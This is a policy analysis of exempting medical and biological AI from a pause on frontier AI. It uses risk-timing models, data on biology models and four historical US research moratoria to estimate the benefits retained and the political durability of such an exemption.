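The lowest estimates of A come from people who doubt that medical AI matters much. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the world economy is too small to support radically better medicine. One of their examples is penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but which stayed a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible in the 1940s. Vaccines likewise depend on refrigeration that engineers first developed for food. On this view, medicines that repair cells molecule by molecule will need industries that don't exist yet, and only agentic AI working across the whole economy could build them quickly.

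All three founded Mechanize, which sells training environments for such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They are also asking what would push human lifespans past 120, which is an unusually ambitious target. A new pill for lung fibrosis needs no new industry, because factories that make pills already exist. Their argument therefore supports a low A for ending ageing and a much higher A for ordinary cures.

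### Money and people

A pause might send more resources to medicine. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories put enormous effort into automating AI research. If a pause banned only that work, companies would have a reason to turn to biology and materials, where they could still make a great deal of money. The essay's guess is that a model trained on biology alone, with the budget of a current frontier model, would be 10 to 100 times more capable in biology.

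That guess looks too high. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which catalogues 1,196 models, concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than computing power does. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that larger protein language models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Idle chips would do little to relieve the shortage of data. Money could help if it paid for experiments that produce new kinds of data, but investors who backed an AI laboratory in the hope of general AI may not want to fund that work.

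The same catalogue is also a reason to expect that B would not fall far. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, and the largest biology training runs are about a hundred times smaller than frontier ones. Most of this work doesn't depend on the companies that a pause would restrict, although companies build a larger share of the best-known models.

Biology models could also grow a lot before they used as much training compute as today's frontier models. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, closing a hundredfold gap would take about three and a half years, if the rules allowed runs of that size. Scientist AI is less well placed to grow, because LawZero relies partly on donated machines to train it.

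### Whether exempt models need the paused ones

Critics of the exemption can argue that narrow models are useful largely because general models keep improving. Several recent comparisons that bear on this have produced conflicting results.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can reason from images of experimental evidence. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, while four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a larger gap between its developers' very large general model and a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. On a task about protein fluorescence, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialised one 2.57. The general model also trained on a version of the data rewritten in more fluent language, so size may not explain all of the difference.

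Specialised models often do better on narrower predictions. In *SC-Arena* (2026), a set of tests about single cells, general models wrote better descriptions of cells, but specialised models beat most of them at naming the cell type. Every model did badly at predicting how a cell responds when something disturbs it, which is close to what a drug developer most wants to know. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a study in which specialised models were better than general-purpose DNA models at predicting how active a gene is. Those general-purpose models are trained only on DNA, so a broader model is not always better, even within biology.

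C is therefore probably high for a model that predicts structures or gene activity, and lower for a system that scientists question in ordinary language. About a fifth of the narrow models in Epoch AI's catalogue are adapted from earlier models, but the most common starting point is ESM-2, which was trained on protein sequences and would itself qualify for the exemption.

A pause would also stop general models from improving, but it would not necessarily remove existing ones. If the rules allowed it, developers could keep attaching new biology models to a language model from before the pause. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that combine the two in this way. Extra training on biological data helped these systems. Training them on worked examples kept improving their results on familiar kinds of problem, but their results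 on unfamiliar kinds soon peaked and then declined. Specialised training is therefore only a partial substitute for a better general model. A strict exemption would not permit even these combined systems, because it would not cover the language model.

The exemption would probably preserve a smaller share of AI's medical benefits as a pause went on. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* accepts this, because general systems would eventually have outperformed specialised ones. If MIRI is right that an ever better medical AI eventually becomes smarter in general, regulators would have to stop the exempt systems too, though MIRI guesses that training on programming, AI research or human psychology makes a system dangerous sooner. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* expects a biology model to stay a biology model even with a frontier budget, since current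 systems generalise poorly beyond their training. If so, regulators could leave the exemption in place for much longer.

### Three illustrative cases

The figures below are illustrations, chosen to show how the factors combine. They are not forecasts.

In the low case, only narrow models stay legal, investors lose interest in AI, and the narrow models depend heavily on better general ones. In the middle case, a general non-agentic system also becomes available, but late, and it is less capable than the agents it replaces. In the high case, Scientist AI works well, laboratories move staff and money into biology, and most of the medical benefit at risk from a pause comes from prediction.

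| Case | A | B | C | Retained share | Delay to a drug that the pause alone would delay by 18 months | Cut in catastrophe risk that justifies a ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | – | – | – | 0% | 18 months | 7.6 points |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% | 17 months | 7.0 points |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 35% | 12 months | 4.9 points |
| High | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 86% | 2 months | 1.0 point |

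The last column keeps the assumption, generous to opponents of a pause, that AI could otherwise prevent every death in the decade.

The middle case is the most plausible for a pause of a few years, but only if a general non-agentic system arrives early enough to be useful. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that by 2030 the physical side of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side. Much of the help scientists would lose in an early pause is therefore with reading and analysis, and a system that only answers questions could supply a good part of it. Until such a system exists, the exemption covers only narrow models, and the share of the medical cost it recovers is probably nearer the low case.

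### The risk limit with exempt AI

Bostrom's launch-or-never model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. The exemption changes the second of these:

highest tolerable risk = 1 − (remaining life without a launch / remaining life after a successful launch)

Suppose exempt AI raises the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. The effect depends on what superintelligence would have offered.

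| Remaining life after a successful launch | Limit without exempt AI | Limit with exempt AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 0% |
| 100 years | 60% | 40% |
| 200 years | 80% | 70% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 96% |

In the first row, exempt AI provides everything superintelligence would, so no risk is worth taking. In the last row, it makes almost no difference, because 20 extra years is very little compared with 1,400. Exempt AI would have to raise remaining life to 700 years to bring the limit on acceptable risk down to 50%, which would mean coming close to ending ageing.

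The exemption is a good answer to people who want cures for cancer and heart disease, but a poor one to people who hope to live for centuries. Opponents of a pause often switch between these two goals, so supporters of the exemption should ask them which one they mean.

If exempt AI delivers only a share of the 20 years, the 33% limit in the first row falls by that share, to 31% in the low case, 22% in the middle case and 5% in the high case. Someone who puts catastrophe risk at 20% and expects only ordinary cures should still narrowly favour a launch in the middle case but oppose it in the high case.

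Discounting future years makes the exemption a stronger reply to the promise of very long life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 20 extra years from exempt AI lower the 1,400-year limit from 44% to 34%, because those years come relatively soon and are discounted less.

### How much longer to wait

Exempt medicine also makes waiting cheaper, because fewer people die in the meantime. A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows by how much. Let *p* be the current catastrophe risk, and suppose that research lowers it continuously at 10% a year. Waiting another year then removes about 0.10 × *p* of risk. The person who waits has a chance *m*, the background mortality, of dying that year, but loses by it only if the launch would have succeeded. The expected loss is *m* × (1 − *p*). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

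0.10 × p = m × (1 − p), so p = m / (m + 0.10)

This version leaves out the small chance of dying each year after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Background mortality | Remaining life without a launch | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay | People alive today who survive both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 years | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
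| 2.0% | 50 years | 17% | 11.0 years | 67% |
| 1.7% | 60 years | 14% | 12.5 years | 70% |

Cutting background mortality from 2.5% to 2% therefore lengthens the best delay from about 9 years to 11. Bostrom's full formula gives nearly the same answers, 9.4 and 11.2 years.

Lengthening the best delay by even two years would take a great deal of medical progress. A fall from 2.5% to 2% means preventing one death in five, or about 12 million of the 62 million deaths each year. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, which is just under 10 million a year. Curing every cancer would therefore fall short of that target and lengthen the best delay by only about a year and a half.

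In this model, the decision to keep waiting depends on the death rate at the time, so the longer delay is still right if treatments have lowered mortality by about the ninth year. But if trials and approval take seven years, those drugs would have to be ready for trials within roughly the first two years of the pause. Without shorter trials, a system that LawZero has yet to build could hardly contribute in time.

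### Bostrom's own exception

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. He writes that the breakthrough might come from AI that falls short of general intelligence, or from specialised applications of a general system that has not been fully released.

His tables include a case where a system is five years away and the risk today is 80%. If background mortality fell to 1/1,400 once the system was ready, the best pause would grow from 2.2 years to 7.4. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be 22.2 years.

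In the comments on the paper, Bostrom suggests that AI might speed up longevity research before superintelligence arrives, and he takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. That follows if a pause stops medical AI too, but the argument is much weaker if medical AI is exempt and keeps improving. Some reason to delay would remain, because an early pause would still deprive exempt systems of later advances in general AI.

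The LessWrong user DaystarEld complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. DaystarEld argues that the main tables, in which the best choice is often to launch at once, are in effect based on a near-zero chance of one. Bostrom replied with further remarks on longevity medicine and brain preservation but gave no numbers.

The criticism is fair, and it applies to supporters of the exemption, who have not estimated the chance either. But a government could start a pause before settling the matter. It could set a review date, see how far death rates had fallen or were about to fall, and then decide whether the extra years were worth it.

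### Misuse of exempt biological models

The exemption does nothing by itself to stop people misusing biological AI models, and few developers guard against misuse. In Epoch AI's catalogue, only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. Without the frontier language models, the share with safeguards falls to 1.4%. Developers have published the weights of about 23% of the models, so anyone can copy and retrain those models, and retraining can remove some safeguards.

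*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* replies that all technology, including search engines, carries this kind of danger, and that existing laws and institutions can handle it better than they could handle AI that improves itself. That comparison is reasonable, but punishing someone after they release a pathogen would not undo the pandemic.

In the timing model, the best delay would fall from 9.2 years to 7.7 if exempt models added half a percentage point to background mortality instead of subtracting it. A 1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity would add that much. Careless design could therefore cancel most of the exemption's gains.

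One possible safeguard is to keep the most sensitive data out of training. The developers of Evo 2 and of the public version of ESM3 filtered out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* explains why nobody knows how well this works. If a dangerous ability comes only from dangerous data, restricting a few datasets would lower the risk and leave most research untouched. But living things share ancestors, so a model might learn much the same things from harmless relatives of the pathogens, in which case the restriction would achieve little.

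The exemption should therefore come with conditions, such as a risk assessment before release and controls on who can use the most capable biological models. These would somewhat reduce the share of medical benefits that the exemption preserves, especially in vaccine and infectious disease research. They still seem worthwhile, because a single serious accident would probably kill people and end the exemption.

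### Benefits outside medicine

Even if the exemption preserved all of AI's medical benefits, a pause would still delay its other benefits. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs across the economy. One reason it gives, according to the summary and critique *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, is that research and development accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. Erdil and Barnett wrote the Epoch piece, so it is not independent support for their claim that medicine needs a larger economy. If they are right about growth, an exemption for science would preserve only a small part of what AI could do for living standards.

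Supporters of a pause can reply that automation would continue with existing models. In a forum discussion, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one participant predicts that economic growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if basic AI intelligence stopped at its 2027 level. Companies would still have years of work adapting existing systems to robots and manual labour. Another participant is very sceptical, and 5% would be extraordinary for a rich country.

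The reply also works only if the pause lets companies keep running general models, which is a separate permission from the exemption. MIRI's draft treaty grants this permission, but the Sanders–Casar bill might not. A supporter who wants to answer the economic objection has to defend the permission, including for agents, and accept whatever risk comes with it.

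## When have medical benefits ended or narrowed a research moratorium?

The United States has several times limited research that some people hoped would produce cures and others thought dangerous or wrong. In four such cases, hopes for medical benefits often narrowed the limit, but none of the limits ended on medical grounds alone. Safety evidence did the most to loosen the first, new presidents lifted the second and third, and officials replaced the fourth with case-by-case review.

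The word "moratorium" covers more than temporary halts. It sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban", as Cook-Deegan notes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the federal commission that considered human cloning in 1997.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and have bacteria copy them. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a harmful new gene might spread. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. The letter acknowledged that there was little evidence of danger and that scientists might have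 to abandon worthwhile experiments.

The letter asked only that scientists carefully weigh plans to work with ordinary animal genes, so it left open the kind of work that later produced insulin. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many had protested it.

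The voluntary pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Medicine had little to do with their decision. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) records that the organisers wanted to play down the benefits, and that David Baltimore opened the meeting by saying the hazards mattered more to the discussion. On the last morning the scientists voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* acknowledged that the technique had no practical applications yet, though some were expected.

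The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in 1976. These set four levels of laboratory security, from the normal practice of a hospital laboratory up to sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Some histories say the moratorium lasted two years because they include the wait for these guidelines.

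Research on neighbouring techniques continued while gene-splicing was paused. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes a new method of reading DNA that cut the time needed to about a tenth, and the first artificial gene, which took 24 researchers nine years. Gene-splicing moved very fast once it resumed, so the field recovered some of the lost time. This rapid progress was also a mild example of the sudden jump that Bostrom fears at the end of an AI pause.

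#### The race for insulin

Insulin was the first medical product to make the value of recombinant DNA obvious. People with diabetes already had insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, but Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly recalled that the company had worried since the early 1970s that supplies might run short. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could make as much as anyone needed.

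The guidelines delayed one of the teams by less than three months. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a loop of DNA that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified loop, which Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior and less safe than the first. The university announced the team's success on 23 May.

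The winner was Genentech, a small new company that assembled the human gene from chemicals. The guidelines were less strict for synthetic genes than for genes taken from human cells. A rival Harvard team that used the natural gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where it failed. Stern attributes Genentech's success mainly to its single goal, whereas university laboratories also had to train students and answer basic scientific questions. The lighter rules probably helped too.

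Genentech's scientists made the first human insulin in August 1978, and the company signed an agreement with Lilly the next day. NIH's ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures was far too low for manufacturing, so Lilly got permission to exceed it. In October 1982 the FDA approved the insulin, which Junod (2007), the agency's historian, calls the world's first recombinant DNA drug.

#### Why Congress never passed a law

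In March 1977 a federal law on recombinant DNA research seemed inevitable. Talbot counts 16 bills that year in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. According to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, they ranged from licensing laboratories to a complete moratorium pending a risk assessment. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber.

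Opponents of the bills used insulin research to support their case. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* cited the newly isolated rat insulin gene, and an eventual cure for cancer, as arguments against Senator Edward Kennedy's plan to license laboratories. But the insulin research also embarrassed the scientists, because the San Francisco team's breach of the guidelines became public that autumn and led to a Senate hearing.

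Some of the lobbying had little to do with patients. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill in 1978 after an amendment weakened the federal standards. Harvard's home city, Cambridge, had earlier halted the riskier experiments for about six months while a citizens' board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board, which included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, then let the work resume with a few extra precautions.

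Meanwhile, NIH loosened its own rules. At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that added DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered the security requirements in December 1978 and exempted the lowest-risk experiments. In July 1981 it extended the exemption to research with K-12, which about 80% of studies used.

Historians disagree about why the rules were loosened. Cook-Deegan stresses that scientists could test the feared dangers and that the rules adapted to what they learned. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the interests of governments and other powerful groups determined the outcome and that the technical problems remained unresolved. The order of events suggests that insulin itself was not decisive. The experts' agreement about K-12 came 14 months before anyone made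 human insulin in bacteria, and the broad exemption came 15 months before patients could buy it. The prospect of insulin did more to weaken the case for a new law than to loosen the existing rules.

### Fetal tissue transplants

In 1987 NIH scientists asked to transplant brain tissue from aborted fetuses into people with Parkinson's disease. Animal experiments suggested the tissue might replace the cells these patients lose. NIH was also funding a study of fetal pancreatic cells as a treatment for diabetes.

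NIH's director could have approved the Parkinson's study himself, but he referred it to his superiors because it was likely to cause controversy. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended federal funding for transplants of tissue from induced abortions until an advisory panel had answered ten questions, most of them about abortion. The suspension did not cover tissue from miscarriages, privately funded work or other research on fetal tissue, for which NIH had awarded 116 grants and contracts the previous year.

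Childress, in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*, describes serving on a 21-member panel whose chairman was a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion. The majority found the research "acceptable public policy" if safeguards kept it from influencing a woman's decision to have an abortion. They compared this research to transplanting organs from murder victims, which nobody takes as approval of murder. Two dissenters replied that regular dealings with abortion clinics would make researchers complicit in abortion.

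The suspension was supposed to last until the panel reported, but the panel's answer did not end it. In 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended it indefinitely because he disagreed with the experts. A conditional halt on AI could also become a ban if the conditions leave the final decision to one official.

Patients and their families then took the dispute to Congress. Anne Udall, whose father Morris Udall had left the House of Representatives with Parkinson's disease, campaigned for the research. Senator Strom Thurmond opposed abortion but supported the transplants, and spoke of his daughter's diabetes. George H. W. Bush's administration proposed a bank of tissue from miscarriages and ectopic pregnancies as a compromise, but many researchers doubted it could supply enough usable tissue. In 1992 Congress voted to lift the ban, but Bush vetoed the bill and the House failed to override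 the veto. Bill Clinton lifted the ban in January 1993, two days after he took office.

Medical hopes had won over some opponents of abortion, but it took an election to change the policy. The treatment then proved disappointing in a federally funded trial published in 2001. Surgeons gave 20 patients fetal cells and another 20 a sham operation. The transplants did not improve patients' overall ratings of their condition, and some recipients later developed severe involuntary movements. The ban had probably delayed knowledge about the treatment by some years without depriving patients of the cure that campaigners had hoped for.

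### Embryonic stem cells

The dispute over stem cells grew out of an older limit on embryo research. From the 1970s, federal rules allowed funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only if an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The government let the board lapse in 1980, so the rules still allowed exceptions but nobody could grant them. Cook-Deegan reports that research continued in private clinics, where the government had little influence over it. MIRI's draft treaty would also leave medical exceptions to a special body, and governments could block them by failing to appoint or fund its staff.

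In 1996 Congress barred NIH from funding research that destroys human embryos. Two years later scientists at the University of Wisconsin, working with private money, isolated stem cells from embryos. Because these cells can grow into any tissue, researchers hoped to use them to replace insulin-producing cells in diabetes, brain cells in Parkinson's disease and damaged nerves in the spine.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise that was in effect an exemption with a cut-off date. The government would fund research on existing embryonic stem cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory), since the embryos they came from were already dead, but not on lines made later. Bush said that more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 21 ever became available to researchers.

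This exemption did not satisfy patients or scientists. The actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, became the best-known campaigners for wider funding, and Nancy Reagan joined them as her husband's Alzheimer's disease worsened. In California, Robert Klein, whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for a 2004 ballot measure to spend $3 billion of state money on stem cell research, which passed with 59% of the vote. Congress twice voted to relax the federal limits, and Bush vetoed both bills. Barack Obama removed the cut-off date in March 2009, though NIH still could not pay for the destruction of embryos.

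Treatments came much more slowly than the campaigns had led voters to expect. The first trial of cells derived from human embryonic stem cells began in 2010, in patients with spinal injuries. Its sponsor, Geron, had used one of the lines Bush had allowed, and abandoned the programme a year later to save money. By the end of 2025 the FDA had not approved any treatment made from embryonic stem cells.

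The best results so far are in diabetes. In a small trial that Vertex Pharmaceuticals reported in 2025, 10 of 12 patients who received a full dose of insulin-producing cells no longer needed insulin injections a year later. They did need drugs to stop their immune systems from attacking the cells. The treatment grew out of work by Douglas Melton at Harvard, who created new cell lines with private money while the federal limits were in force. As with Genentech's insulin, researchers worked in a way that the rules still allowed.

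The federal limits were in force for less than eight of the 27 years between the isolation of the cells and Vertex's results, so they can explain only part of the wait. Even without the limits, it would have been hard to grow the right kind of cell, keep it alive in a patient and prove that it was safe. Supporters of an AI exemption should therefore be careful about promising particular cures, because voters may blame the exemption when the cures are late.

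### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them deadlier or more contagious. This is called gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to have such effects on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. Influenza researchers had already held a voluntary pause in 2012.

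This time the exemption was explicit from the beginning. The head of a funding agency could let a project continue if it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Virologists soon asked for exemptions, and those studying MERS had an especially strong case. The disease had been killing people in the Middle East since 2012, and researchers wanted to test vaccines and drugs in mice before giving them to people. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so the researchers had to adapt the virus to infect them. The pause was meant to prevent this kind of change because it made the virus more dangerous to a mammal.

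The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH eventually exempted ten of them, five on MERS and five on influenza. There is still no approved MERS vaccine, but scientists later used mice infected with an adapted MERS virus to test the antiviral drug remdesivir and a prototype vaccine similar to those used against Covid-19. This benefit was real, but it was indirect and much less visible to patients than a new supply of insulin.

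The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review of individual projects before funding. Reviewers had to decide whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. Medical benefit, previously a ground for exemption, became one of the normal tests for approval.

The limit returned in a broader form in May 2025. After years of argument over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the White House had a new policy. Agencies could still make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office. He also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

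### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Exemption from the start? | How concrete was the medical benefit? | Were patients visible? | What the exemption did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly: the 1974 letter deferred only two kinds of experiment | High: a reliable supply of a known drug | Hardly | Grew until it covered most of the research |
| Fetal tissue | Partly: miscarriages and private funding were outside the ban | Moderate: early transplants for Parkinson's | Yes | Failed to relieve the pressure |
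| Stem cells | Yes, for existing cell lines | Low at first: treatments were many years away | Very | Failed to relieve the pressure |
| Gain-of-function | Yes, for urgent public-health work | Moderate: a way to test drugs and vaccines | No | Relieved some pressure until a review process replaced the pause |

The research with the most concrete benefits did not always attract the strongest campaigns. Stem cell research had the fewest results but the most famous supporters, while few patients campaigned for insulin, the clearest success. People with diabetes already had a treatment, but paralysed people did not. An AI pause might therefore face the strongest opposition over diseases that AI is least likely to cure soon.

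Exemptions relieved pressure on a moratorium when they let researchers do work they wanted to do. NIH exempted almost half of the paused gain-of-function projects. Bush's list of cell lines looked generous when he announced it, but scientists soon found that most of the lines were unavailable, and the list became an argument against his policy. An AI exemption that covers only narrow scientific models could likewise become an argument against the pause if biologists find that they need a general system and Scientist AI is not ready.

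Recombinant DNA was the only case in which the limit ended mainly through a widening exemption. This was reasonable because NIH had evidence for each large step. An AI pause runs the risk that companies might win similar steps without similar evidence, for example by persuading a regulator to treat a slightly more agentic system as just another research tool. The rules would need to specify in advance what a developer must show before the exemption widens.

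### Why an AI pause would be harder to hold

Much more money is at stake in AI than was at stake in early recombinant DNA research. When Genentech began its work on insulin, it was a start-up with no income. Established drug companies did not see the DNA rules as much of a threat. A trade report filed with a letter from Fornell (1977), a patent administrator, found that these companies thought they could meet federal laws more easily than other laboratories. The investment boom criticised in Yih's *Recombinant DNA* (1980) came after NIH had loosened the guidelines. Leading technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, largely on data centres for AI, so a pause would threaten investments they have already made. Medical benefits would be one of their most sympathetic arguments against a pause. The exemption could weaken that argument, but the companies would still want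 the pause to end.

The government also had more control over the earlier research because it paid for much of it. The fetal tissue, stem cell and gain-of-function limits all worked by withholding federal money. The DNA guidelines bound only federally funded work, as Irving Johnson points out, though Lilly and other companies chose to follow them. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a pause would need a law or an agreement between the companies. In 1977 Congress failed to pass a law on DNA research, even though it faced much weaker commercial opposition than an AI pause would.

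AI is also a broader technology than recombinant DNA. A single general AI model can suggest a drug, write software and help design its successor. Recombinant DNA had many possible uses outside medicine (Talbot lists chemicals, fuels and metal extraction), but each needed its own engineered organism, which a regulator could examine separately.

In one respect, an exemption for AI is easier to justify to opponents than one for fetal tissue or embryo research. Opponents of that research objected to the source of the cells, so no medical use could satisfy them. People who fear superintelligence have no comparable objection to a program that predicts protein structures. They can accept medical AI without giving up their reason for the pause, provided that it really is a different kind of system from the ones they fear.

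Evidence that would justify ending an AI pause may be much harder to obtain. Scientists could feed weakened bacteria to animals and count the surviving bacteria, and a mistake with one strain would probably have harmed a limited number of people. Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test whether it would seize control. Researchers can study weaker systems, but stronger ones may behave differently. An AI pause might therefore last much longer than the seven months before Asilomar, and the exemption would have to withstand pressure from patients and companies throughout.

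## Would biomedical researchers support a pause with an exemption?

Biomedical researchers would be the exemption's main users, but no published survey appears to cover their views on an AI pause, with or without an exemption. Surveys show that most life scientists use AI and that researchers in general rely heavily on general-purpose chatbots. Life scientists have also accepted limits on their own research when the limits were narrow and imposed little burden. An exemption for narrow models alone would probably disappoint many of them, but they might well accept one that also let them keep today's general models.

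### What researchers have told surveys

BioInformatics Inc.'s *Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Everywhere in Life Science Labs in 2026* (2026) surveyed 408 life scientists in April 2025. It found that 87% used AI at work, up from 75% in 2023, but half had at least one negative association with it. In BioLiterate's *The State of AI in Bio 2026* (2026), nearly two-thirds of 115 biomedical professionals used or experimented with AI in their daily work. That group included clinicians and company leaders, so the lower figure doesn't mean that use fell.

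The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) reports on a small British survey that covered regulation. Of the 63 people who responded in March, 79% used AI in their research, and 73% expected it to have a positive effect on that research. They worried about losing critical thinking and writing skills, invented data and references, data protection, and the environment. The society's summary of their concerns does not mention losing control of AI.

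Britain relies on existing laws, such as those on data protection, to regulate AI and has no law specific to it. In the same survey, about 25 people agreed with this approach, 21 disagreed and 17 were unsure. The sample is too small to show whether more microbiologists agree or disagree.

American evidence covers science more broadly. CSTEPS's *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?* summarises a nationally representative survey of 232 university scientists and engineers, 65% of whom used generative AI. The full paper, *Generative AI and academic scientists in US universities*, reports that 88% wanted academic institutions to lead its regulation and 71% supported some federal involvement. It concludes that respondents preferred cautious, evidence-based policies to outright government bans.

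That preference should worry supporters of a pause, but it doesn't show that respondents would oppose one. The study was about generative AI in university teaching and research, and a professor could want universities to set the rules for that and still want Congress to stop superintelligence. Respondents' views on regulation also changed with how the survey presented the risks, so a future poll about a pause should test several wordings.

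Researchers are unlikely to agree. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), based on a survey of 4,003 American academics in late 2025, describes deep divisions over AI. Angelini and Lyrvall's *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) analysed how comfortable 3,785 PhD students in science and medicine were with using AI for tasks such as designing experiments or writing an article. Some were comfortable with nearly everything, some with very little, and others were undecided.

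### Narrow models in papers, chatbots every day

The best argument for expecting support comes from which models scientists use in published research. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how about half a million papers used foundation models, large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. In biology and chemistry, models built for biology were the most common kind. Across all fields, nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. Scientists also tended to use models that were at least three years old when their papers came out.

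If that lag continued, a typical paper published three years into a pause would use a model that predated the pause. Many laboratories might not notice the pause in their main scientific software for years.

But these data end in 2024 and miss much of what researchers do with chatbots, because a biologist who asks a chatbot to fix some code rarely cites it. *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), a press release from the publisher Springer Nature, reports that general-purpose models made up 75.9% of the AI tools that respondents mentioned in a survey of 10,480 researchers in all fields. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a survey by another publisher, Wiley, in which 80% of more than 2,400 researchers relied on general-purpose chatbots.

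*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with records of how people use Google's Gemini. It found that scientists used general models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields. A laboratory that kept its protein model but lost its chatbot would still have the predictions, though its staff would spend longer writing the code to analyse them.

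In 2024, Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* reported that over half of biomedical researchers were strongly interested in generative AI made for biomedicine, though only 14% had used any. A pause that moved money and engineers into such tools could appeal to them. However, many of these tools are language models adapted to medicine, which a strict exemption would not cover.

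### Limits that life scientists set for themselves

Like the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975, flu researchers later restricted their own field. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this research.

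The signatories stopped experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as work with the viruses that already did so in ferrets. They continued to study natural strains. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and no breach became public. In January 2013, the researchers declared it over for countries that had settled their safety rules, so laboratories with American funding had to wait a little longer. Both teams had published their original results by then, so the pause mainly delayed their next experiments by a year. It did not prevent a compulsory pause, because the US government's 2014 pause on gain-of-function research covered much of the same work.

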